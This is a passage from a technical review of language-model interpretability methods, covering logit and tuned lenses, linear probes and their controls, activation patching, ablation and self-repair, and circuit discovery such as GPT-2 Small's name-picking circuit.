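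Some of these questions named the object's colour or size. Fedzechkina and colleagues analysed the properties a question mentioned separately from those it didn't. The probes could recover both, but recovered the mentioned ones more accurately. The figures for people may partly reflect the question, because a photo with a skateboard usually has a person in it too. That doesn't explain the results for the generated scenes, where the researchers could also recover some properties of background objects.

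Information can therefore reach the logits without affecting the answer. It changes the scores of words that were unlikely to rank first but barely moves the margin between "Yes" and "No". Someone who can see the scores may still learn things that the one-word answer doesn't reveal, and many commercial services expose the top 20. A probe for the presence of a person reached 58% in the same model using only the top 20 scores.

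### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Function vectors are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) built them by averaging activations over prompts with worked examples of a task and subtracting the average over prompts without examples. Nadaf then added each vector to runs without examples and measured how often the model gave the right answer. Nadaf also applied the logit lens to runs without the added vector and checked whether the right token was among the lens's top ten.

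The study covered 12 tasks in six models, or 72 cases, with 10% accuracy as the threshold for success. Both steering and the lens succeeded in 58 cases, and both failed in one. In ten cases steering succeeded but the lens failed at every layer, and in three only the lens succeeded. On capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy while the lens peaked at 5.6%.

The vectors themselves mostly looked like gibberish through the logit lens. In every model, correct answers made up less than 4% of a vector's top 50 tokens on average. Steering also worked best in early layers, long before answers became readable. Nadaf concludes that these vectors act as instructions that later layers carry out, which would explain why they don't resemble any particular answer.

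The ten mismatches are less striking than they first appear, because steering was scored more leniently than the lens. Steering counted as a success if the answer appeared anywhere in a short generated text, up to five tokens long for most tasks, whereas the lens was scored only on the answer's first token at a single position. At the last layer, the logit lens is the model's own next-token prediction, so if a steered model names the capital immediately, the capital must appear in the lens output at that layer. But when Nadaf applied the lens to steered runs of Llama on capitals, its success rate never exceeded 7.8%. This suggests that the answer often came a token or more later, or began with a different token from the one used for scoring.

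Nadaf also tried a tuned lens restricted to a diagonal matrix, and 13 of 14 mismatches remained (the main check had counted ten mismatches). A diagonal matrix can rescale each coordinate but not mix coordinates, so this lens could not correct a rotation between layers, although a full tuned lens can. A small nonlinear network trained on the activations recovered the answer in five of the ten original cases, so in those five the information was present in a form the lenses did not decode.

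### From a readable word to a used one

A word's high rank in a readout is good evidence that the vector contains something related to that word, provided the lens doesn't list the same word for every input. It is weaker evidence that the model uses that information. With the tuned lens, the word may be the fitted map's prediction of the model's final output. The Jacobian lens is closer to a causal measure, but its derivative is averaged over other texts, so the direction may have no effect on the current prompt. Testing for an effect requires changing the vector. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" inside Claude, the number of legs it gave changed from 8 to 6. Even a correct answer that ranks first in a middle layer may rank below another word in the final output.

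The absence of a word shows even less. Barez and colleagues say that all three lenses work mainly with single tokens, so a concept with no one-token name may appear in pieces or not at all. Models can also use a property without representing its name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage where the next word should be an adjective, and it predicted "unacceptable", but "adjective" never appeared among the lens's top tokens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, the label appeared at three positions in the same passage, although Claude had relied on the grammatical category both times.

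## What probes can decode and how well that predicts behaviour

A lens can miss a property that the model never puts into words, as the Jacobian lens missed "adjective" in Claude. Probes avoid this because the researcher picks the property in advance and trains a small classifier to recover it from the model's activations. But the classifier learns too, so a good score may be due to the model, the probe or the choice of examples.

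### How a linear probe works

Suppose the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A researcher runs the model on many labelled sentences, records the vector $h$ at one layer and position, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for plural subjects and low for singular ones. The model itself doesn't change. With more than two classes, the probe has one weight vector per class and a softmax. Its accuracy is the share of new examples that it classifies correctly. Some studies instead report the AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

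A probe's accuracy has to be measured on examples it wasn't trained on, because a probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit any labels for 48 training prompts. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) randomly shuffled the labels of 48 prompts, and the probe still classified all 48 correctly. On prompts left out of training, its accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing.

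### Accuracy that comes from somewhere else

Even a good score on new examples can reflect what the probe has memorised. A probe for parts of speech could work out from the vector which word it is looking at and learn that "table" is usually a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag in every sentence. Grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. These are the results for ELMo, a language model that predates the current transformers:

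| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP gains 0.1 points on the real task and is far better at memorising. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because word identity is easier to decode from the first layer.

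Selectivity is still an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because "love" always has the same tag in the task but can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the activations came from a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as on the probe.

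Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate successful hidden states from failed ones. Because success rates varied by position in the text, a probe could do well just by inferring the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

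A probe can also succeed by picking up on the wording of the prompt. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. A classifier that saw only word frequencies reached 54.6%. The model's internal processing therefore accounts for at most about 9 points of the probe's advantage over guessing, unless the two classifiers succeed on different texts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), classifiers that used only word frequencies detected toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accepts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

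That rule is sensible for deciding whether the model has computed something beyond the wording, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses a cue that is in the wording. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that probes and simple classifiers based on word sequences could both distinguish human-written German texts from AI-written ones. The models' answers did not distinguish them, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

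Two further safeguards concern the choice of examples. The first is to test the probe on a category absent from training. Frank trained probes for politically sensitive prompts on five topics and tested them on a sixth. Their accuracy averaged 94% to 100% at the best layer of each of eight models, although some test sets contained only two prompts. The second is to use counterfactual pairs, in which the two examples differ only in the few words that reverse the correct label. If the probe tracks the property, its prediction should reverse too.

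### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

If probes measured knowledge that models rely on, then the better a probe can decode syntax from a model, the fewer grammatical mistakes that model should make. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters.

Their probes looked for dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The patients care for Adam", for example, "patients" depends on "care". The main probe learns a matrix $B$ such that

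$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between words $i$ and $j$ in the tree. Its score is the share of links that it recovers. A second probe is a variant of this one, and a third predicts directly which word each word depends on. To measure behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues used BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one.

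Across the 32 models, recovering 10 percentage points more of the links was associated with only about 1.3 points more accuracy on BLiMP. That relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.12) and explained about 5% of the variation. The third probe's scores showed no relationship with accuracy. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement, such as the match between "herself" and "Mary", gave a significant result, and it did so for two of the three probes. But a control probe trained on word similarity also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms, where it should have been irrelevant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suspect that the anaphor result is spurious.

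The study also tested whether the probe recovered the particular link that decides each pair, such as the one from a verb to its subject. On three of four difficult sets, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time in most models, while two coin flips would match 50% of the time.

With only 32 models, the comparison could have missed a modest relationship. Models may also represent grammar differently from the linguists' trees. The study included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models use the structure that the probes decode. It does show that a syntax probe's score poorly predicts how well a model handles grammar.

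### A gap between the probe and the answer

*Causal Tongue-Tie* compares a probe's answer with the model's own answer to the same question in the same run. The 80 test questions describe worlds that contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the correct answer follows from the description. The researchers trained the probe and chose its layer using only questions that agree with common sense. On the test questions, the probe recovered the correct answer at least 96.9% of the time in each of eight chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models' own yes/no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. The gap between the two accuracies, which is the study's main measure, was about 50 points at every model size.

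The study counts an answer as encoded only if the probe also reverses its prediction on the counterfactual pair and two sham versions of the readout perform at chance. One sham repeats the whole fitting procedure on questions about made-up entities, and the other uses random directions. In a separate check, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points below the real ones. The logit lens at the same depth scored only 50% to 58%, so the information was not yet in a form that favoured the right word.

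In Qwen2.5 7B, the direction also affected the output. In a test on 30 pairs of prompts with opposite answers, removing the direction eliminated 96% of the difference in next-token probabilities within pairs. Removing the sham direction eliminated 32%, and removing a random one had almost no effect. Yet pushing the activation along the direction towards its value on commonsense questions changed the accuracy of the answers by at most 2.5 points. Copying in the whole state from a matched commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but this was at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, where the state already contains most of the other question's answer.

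The probe may have learned something simpler than causal direction, because the labels partly coincide with the format of the question. The researchers acknowledge this and built six stricter families of questions to separate causal direction from format. On these, a probe in Qwen2.5 14B and the model itself were both right every time, so the gap between them disappeared. When the researchers left two of the families out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3% while the model still answered every question correctly, so a probe can fail on information that the model uses.

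The wording of the question also made a large difference. Qwen2.5 7B was right on 26% of the original questions when it had to answer yes or no, and on 99% when it had to choose between options A and B, which stated the two causal directions. The information can evidently reach the output, but whether it does depends on the form of answer the prompt requests.

### Agents that don't act on what a probe can read

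Games make it possible to calculate what a piece of information would be worth if the model acted on it. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had three open models play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. A linear probe at the last token of the prompt estimated those probabilities. If $b(a')$ is the estimated probability of the opponent's action $a'$ and $u(a,a')$ is the model's payoff, the best response is

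$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{a'} b(a')\,u(a,a')$$

Suppose the opponent plays A 70% of the time and B otherwise. If playing A gives the model a payoff of 2 against A and 6 against B, its expected payoff is 3.2. If playing B gives it 5 against A and 1 against B, its expected payoff is 3.8, so the model should play B.

Playing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement. The models played poorly partly because they preferred the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. The probes were more accurate than the models' verbal estimates in four of five tasks across the study's three kinds of game.

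Sobotka and colleagues then pushed the activations along the probe's direction, towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices closer to the intended strategy in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In a poker game, one model's rate was near chance.

The probe's direction may differ from the one the model uses, or be only part of it, in which case steering would be weak even if the model acted well on its own representation. Sobotka and colleagues reply to this objection that the payoff comparison involves no steering, so it holds whatever the model's internal representation is. They add that heads and MLPs read the stream linearly, so a later component could read anything that a linear probe can. If the model uses a different, less accurate representation, they count that as a failure to use the available information.

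The reply supports the claim that the models could have played better with the information they had, but it is weaker evidence that they held an accurate belief and ignored it. The probe learned its direction from the true strategies in thousands of games, and a model component that could read this direction may not have learned to do so. Estimating the opponent's strategy is also roughly a matter of counting past moves, and a linear predictor given only the game history did it nearly as well as the probe. The payoff result may therefore show only that the models fail to act on a simple tally. The probes clearly beat that predictor on harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium, but the payoff comparison didn't use those.

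Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small maze where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Before the model began to reason, probes identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open with 100% accuracy on states absent from training, which is unsurprising because the prompt describes the current state. Probes for location were exactly right 34.8% of the time and within one step 95.5% of the time. All of these figures fell after reasoning, with exact location accuracy dropping to 13.1%.

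The model's actions nevertheless became more consistent with the decoded state. Okcu and colleagues define the belief-action gap as the expected value lost by taking the model's action instead of the best action under the decoded state. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after. The action values used to compute it come from a model fitted to the agent's own choices. Before reasoning, that fitted model predicted only 29.2% of held-out actions, when guessing among four would give 25%, so the 0.467 figure deserves little weight. Three examples show a mismatch without relying on these estimates. In each, the agent tried to move in a direction that it correctly reported, in a separate query, was blocked by a wall.

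Changing the written reasoning affected the model's choice much more than changing its activations. Adding a sentence that endorsed the model's second choice made it switch every time when its first choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. Adding a steering vector for a chosen action to the last 12 reasoning tokens produced that action 3.6% of the time, the same rate as a random vector. Okcu and colleagues chose this site because a probe there could predict how decided the model was. That is different from which action the model favours, so the weak steering is less surprising. They say that other interventions might work.

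### Why the position matters

Information that a model computes while reading a text has to reach the position where the model answers. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families five kinds of yes/no judgement. They trained one set of probes on the tokens of the text being judged (the sample tokens) and another on the tokens of the answer (the output tokens).

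They compared probe accuracy with the accuracy of the answers across models, tasks and ways of prompting, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For output tokens, τ was 0.62. For sample tokens, it was −0.15, so a model whose sample tokens contained more of the relevant information was no more likely to answer well. The link was stronger at the output tokens for individual questions too:

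| Judgement | τ at sample tokens | τ at output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Grammar | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Consistent reasoning | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| What a character believes | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Part of the output-token correlation may arise because the probe is detecting the answer itself. Once the model has produced "yes", the vector at that position starts from the embedding of "yes". These probes agreed with the answers most in the early layers, which fits this explanation.

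Waldis and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty with an intervention. They placed the instruction before the text and stopped attention heads at the sample tokens from attending to it. The models' accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points. When they stopped all later tokens from attending to the instruction, accuracy fell by 58 points. Probe accuracy in that case fell by 0.8 points at the sample tokens and 3 at the output tokens. The instruction evidently matters mostly after the model has read the text. Waldis and colleagues treat the 58 points as an upper limit, because a model that cannot read the instruction may also fail to answer in the required yes/no form.

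Laubrock's experiments support the same conclusion. Fine-tuning had changed two models' answers about who wrote a text, and Laubrock swapped states between versions of each model saved at different stages of training. From the middle layers onwards, this transferred the change when the swapped states were at positions after the text, but not when they were those of the text itself.

A linear probe's accuracy on new examples is a lower bound on how accurately the best linear probe could decode a property from the activations at one layer and position. That accuracy would be the same whether or not any attention head or MLP reads the property.

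## Replacing and removing components to test their effect

To test whether a model uses information that a probe can decode, researchers change part of the computation and check whether the output changes. They either replace an activation with its value from another run (activation patching) or remove a component's output (ablation).

### Activation patching in three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The procedure takes three runs:

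1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as one MLP's output, with the value saved from the clean run.

If the third run shifts the answer from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks and affects the answer. A common measure is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

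$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the clean run, −1.0 in the corrupted run and 2.0 in the patched run. The patch closes 3 logits of the 4-logit gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so the effect is 0.75. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component they want to test. The effects need not add up to 1, because if one component passes information to another, patching either of them can close the same part of the gap.

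Zhang and Nanda credit the technique to Vig and colleagues (2020), who used causal mediation analysis to study gender bias in language models. Mediation analysis separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Here the prompt is the cause and the activation is the intermediate variable. The third run keeps the corrupted prompt and restores only that activation to its clean value, so any change in the output must come through that activation.

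Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Neither would find a component that makes the model name a place, because a place name is the natural completion of all three prompts.

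### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Copying clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Researchers can also do the reverse (noising), copying corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the activation is necessary to keep the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda show why the results can differ, using three components where only C affects the output directly:

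| How C works | Patches that restore the answer | Patches that break the answer |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | C only | A, B or C |
| C needs either A or B | A, B or C | C only |

If component C needs input from both A and B, restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted. If either input is enough for C, corrupting only A has no effect because B is still intact. A researcher who only restores components, or only corrupts them, could therefore miss both A and B.

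Restoring part of a circuit (the set of components and connections that produce a behaviour) can also be enough to restore the answer. In another example from the same paper, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize" even though the head is still corrupted, because that activation already includes the head's effect from the clean run. Restoring only the head doesn't bring back "Prize", because the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted.

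### Following one route

Ordinary patching changes the input to every later component that reads the patched activation. Path patching changes only what one chosen component receives from another, so it tests a single connection. In the "Nobel Peace" circuit, it could show whether the embedding of "Peace" matters as an input to the head, to the neuron, or to both.

Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A might affect the output only through head B, or it might affect the output directly while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second arrangement.

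Researchers can test whether information moves between positions by blocking attention, as Waldis and colleagues did with instructions. They set the chosen attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those weights zero. In the Michael Jordan prompt, blocking attention from "of" to "Jordan" in different ranges of layers could show in which layers the sport moves from "Jordan" to "of". If blocking has no effect, "of" could still receive the sport through a position in between. Blocking also increases a head's attention to the other positions, because the remaining weights still sum to one.

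### What to put in place of an activation

Ablation needs only one prompt, but the researcher has to choose what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text.

Setting a component's output to zero can damage the model even if the component carries no information about the prompt, because the component may write nearly the same vector for every input and later layers may depend on that constant. Mean ablation preserves the constant. Resample ablation does too, and it gives later layers a value that the component actually produces, although there may be no text that would produce that value together with the other activations in the run.

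Researchers can also corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its word embeddings. Zhang and Nanda compared this with replacing a word with a similar one, such as another landmark. For factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching groups of MLPs in the early-middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swaps.

Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise does more than remove information. In GPT-2 Small's circuit for predicting a name, the heads that copy the name normally put 58% of their attention on the correct one. With noise, they put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other name. Restoring one earlier group of heads recovered all of the logit difference after a swap (a normalised effect of 1.04), but only about half after noise (0.49). They therefore recommend swaps where possible, though they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. On some arithmetic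 tasks, swaps gave the sharper peak.

### How the measure affects the result

How important a patch looks can depend on the measure used. Probabilities cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that work against the correct answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so patching in a harmful head could lower it by only 0.03 on average. Their threshold for detecting a head was almost as large, and they missed one of the two known harmful heads when they measured probability but found both when they measured the logit difference.

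The logit difference has its own weakness, because a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. In the Paris example, a patch that made the two cities' logits equal would move the logit difference from −1.0 to 0. The normalised effect would be 0.25, even if the patch carried no information about the Eiffel Tower. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust this measure most, but advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

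Patching several layers together measures their combined effect, which cannot be assigned to the middle layer alone. When Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring MLPs at once in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects.

### Gradient approximations

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which is slow for large models. A gradient gives a cheaper estimate. If $F$ is the output measure and $a$ is a component's activation, then

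$$F(a_{\text{clean}}) - F(a_{\text{corrupted}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a F$$

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all components at once. This use of gradients is called attribution patching.

The estimate can fail when the response is nonlinear. In the earlier spider example, raising $h$ from 0 to 1 adds 5 to the score for "eight", but the gradient at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero. Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean values, which here gives 5. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe gradients as a quick way to rank components before testing them with real interventions.

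### Later components can compensate

Removing an important component can do less damage than expected from the loss of its direct contribution to the answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated each layer's attention and MLP outputs in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts. In most layers, the damage was smaller than the direct contribution.

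McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads of layer 18 on one prompt and found that the heads of layer 20 then added more to the logit of the word that layer 18 had been promoting. They call this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later MLPs that had been lowering the word's logit also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

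If a backup head takes over when a head is removed, another head can do what the original did. No such replacement has happened when a later MLP simply erases less. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7. The head's net contribution is 0.3, so removing it lowers the logit by 0.3, because the MLP's subtraction disappears too. Compared with the 1.0 the head added directly, this small drop makes it look as though something had made up for the other 0.7.

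Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text, using a million tokens for many of the models. Self-repair was common among later heads but varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

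Even heads in the last layer of Pythia 1B showed self-repair, although no other head or MLP reads their output. The cause is the final normalisation. If $S$ and $S'$ are its divisors before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head usually shortens the final vector, which makes the divisor smaller and enlarges all the remaining contributions. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor hides more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they caution that this figure is rough.

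A few neurons often account for much of the remaining repair. When one head was removed from Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons had been erasing the head's contribution before it was removed. Different neurons compensated on different prompts, so a researcher cannot prevent the repair by switching off one fixed set.

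Some of this compensation is a side effect of the intervention, but layers also counteract each other in normal runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to write a vector that points partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2. If the two vectors were equally long, the second layer would cancel a fifth of what the first had written.

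To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. When they doubled it, the next layer wrote more strongly in the opposite direction. When they removed it, the next layer often wrote in the missing contribution's direction, especially early in the network. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, but didn't test this explanation. GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern cannot explain all self-repair.

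### Direct and total effects

A small ablation effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is idle. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect, where every other component keeps its original output, from the total effect, where later components can respond. Direct logit attribution approximates the direct effect, and ordinary ablation measures the total effect. Comparing the two narrows down the explanation:

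| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component supports the answer, and little compensates for its loss |
| Large | Small | Something compensates, or later components were already cancelling the contribution |
| Small | Large | The component works through later components |
| Small | Small | The component has little influence on this answer, or another route can replace its indirect influence |

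When a component's direct effect is large but its total effect is small, researchers can ablate it and measure the direct effect of every later component again. A head that now supports the output more is acting as a backup, and an MLP that now opposes it less was erasing the ablated component's contribution. Holding the divisor in the final normalisation fixed removes the part of these changes that normalisation causes. When both effects are small, ablating the component together with its suspected backups can reveal whether it had an indirect role.

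Self-repair is usually incomplete, which limits the harm it does to circuit research. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so researchers can generally still identify the most important ones even when their measured effects shrink. Components near the threshold for inclusion in a circuit are more likely to be misclassified.

### How reliably the methods recover circuits

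Automated methods use these interventions, or gradient estimates of their effects, to search for a small circuit that reproduces a behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared such methods on a benchmark of four tasks and five models. Gradient-based methods and methods that optimise a mask over the model's connections to decide which to keep performed best.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports a competition on the same benchmark that scored methods by how faithfully their circuits reproduced the model's behaviour across a range of circuit sizes. Combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well.

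A method's ranking on a benchmark may not carry over to other tasks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a version of EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, had the best average score on the MIB benchmark. They compared EAP-IG with ACDC, a slower method that tests connections by patching and removes those with little effect. On a copying task in Pythia 1.4B, ACDC's circuits gave the right answer 88% of the time, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size did so 2% of the time. EAP-IG circuits needed five times as many connections to reach 60%.

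A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a circuit is the only one that works. In the copying task, a model has to predict "D" after a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C". Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

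Circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were larger. If these differences reflected different mechanisms, connections found for only one band should mainly help with that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding such connections to the core of connections found in all five conditions. In Pythia 1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others.

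In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. Swapping internal states between prompts from different bands also transferred the answer at least 94% of the time. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits differ in structure but appear to perform the same computation.

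Their tests could detect real specialisation when it existed. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing. Ablations had already shown that six of these models relied on different components for the two rules. In those six, connections specific to one rule's circuit gave no benefit on the other rule.

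Some differences between the frequency bands remain. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits for common tokens reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare tokens, while circuits for rare tokens reached 92.1% on common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the rare-token circuits being larger. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, specific connections again helped other bands nearly as much as their own, but the asymmetry reversed in four of five models. The copying circuits also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band. This advantage disappeared under zero ablation, but that is weak evidence because the larger models then performed near chance. The study didn't test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features within a component.

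The way researchers evaluate a circuit can hide such problems. Many studies preserve all of a selected component's outgoing connections, including those the discovery method rejected. In Pythia 1.4B, this raised the measured accuracy of the shared core, the connections found in all five conditions, from 12% to about 97%. Repeating the search can show which connections it finds consistently. Between 87% and 93% of the connections specific to one band appeared in only one of three searches, while 57% to 82% of those in the shared core appeared in all three.

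## Circuits that carry names and facts to the answer position

With enough patches and ablations, researchers can trace an answer from the words of the prompt to the final logits. They have done this in most detail for prompts whose answer is either a name mentioned earlier or a fact the model learned in training.

### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". GPT-2 Small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of sentences like this, with an average gap of 3.56. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains most of this gap with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

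They used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back to the names. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. The main steps, in the order the model performs them, are:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", which earlier heads have marked as following that name. The output of both groups indicates that the name is a repeat and where it first occurred.
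2. At "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this information.
3. Also at "to", name mover heads attend to the names and raise the logit of whichever they attend to. The S-inhibition heads alter the name movers' queries so that they attend less to "John", which leaves "Mary".

The information that travels from the second "John" to "to" is mostly a position in the text. When Wang and colleagues altered the position signal in the output of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit gap shrank at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

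If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause more mistakes. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts where the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" again instead, the share was 0.4%.

When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, 87% of the logit gap remained. They then removed the same sets of heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the effects. The effects matched for random sets and for whole groups such as the name movers, but a search for the worst case found sets for which the circuit and the full model differed by up to 3.09 logits. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can matter when others are missing. An earlier test had already suggested such redundancy,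 since removing all three name movers from the model shrank the gap by only 5%. Eight backup heads, now part of the circuit, made up for the loss, in the first known case of self-repair.

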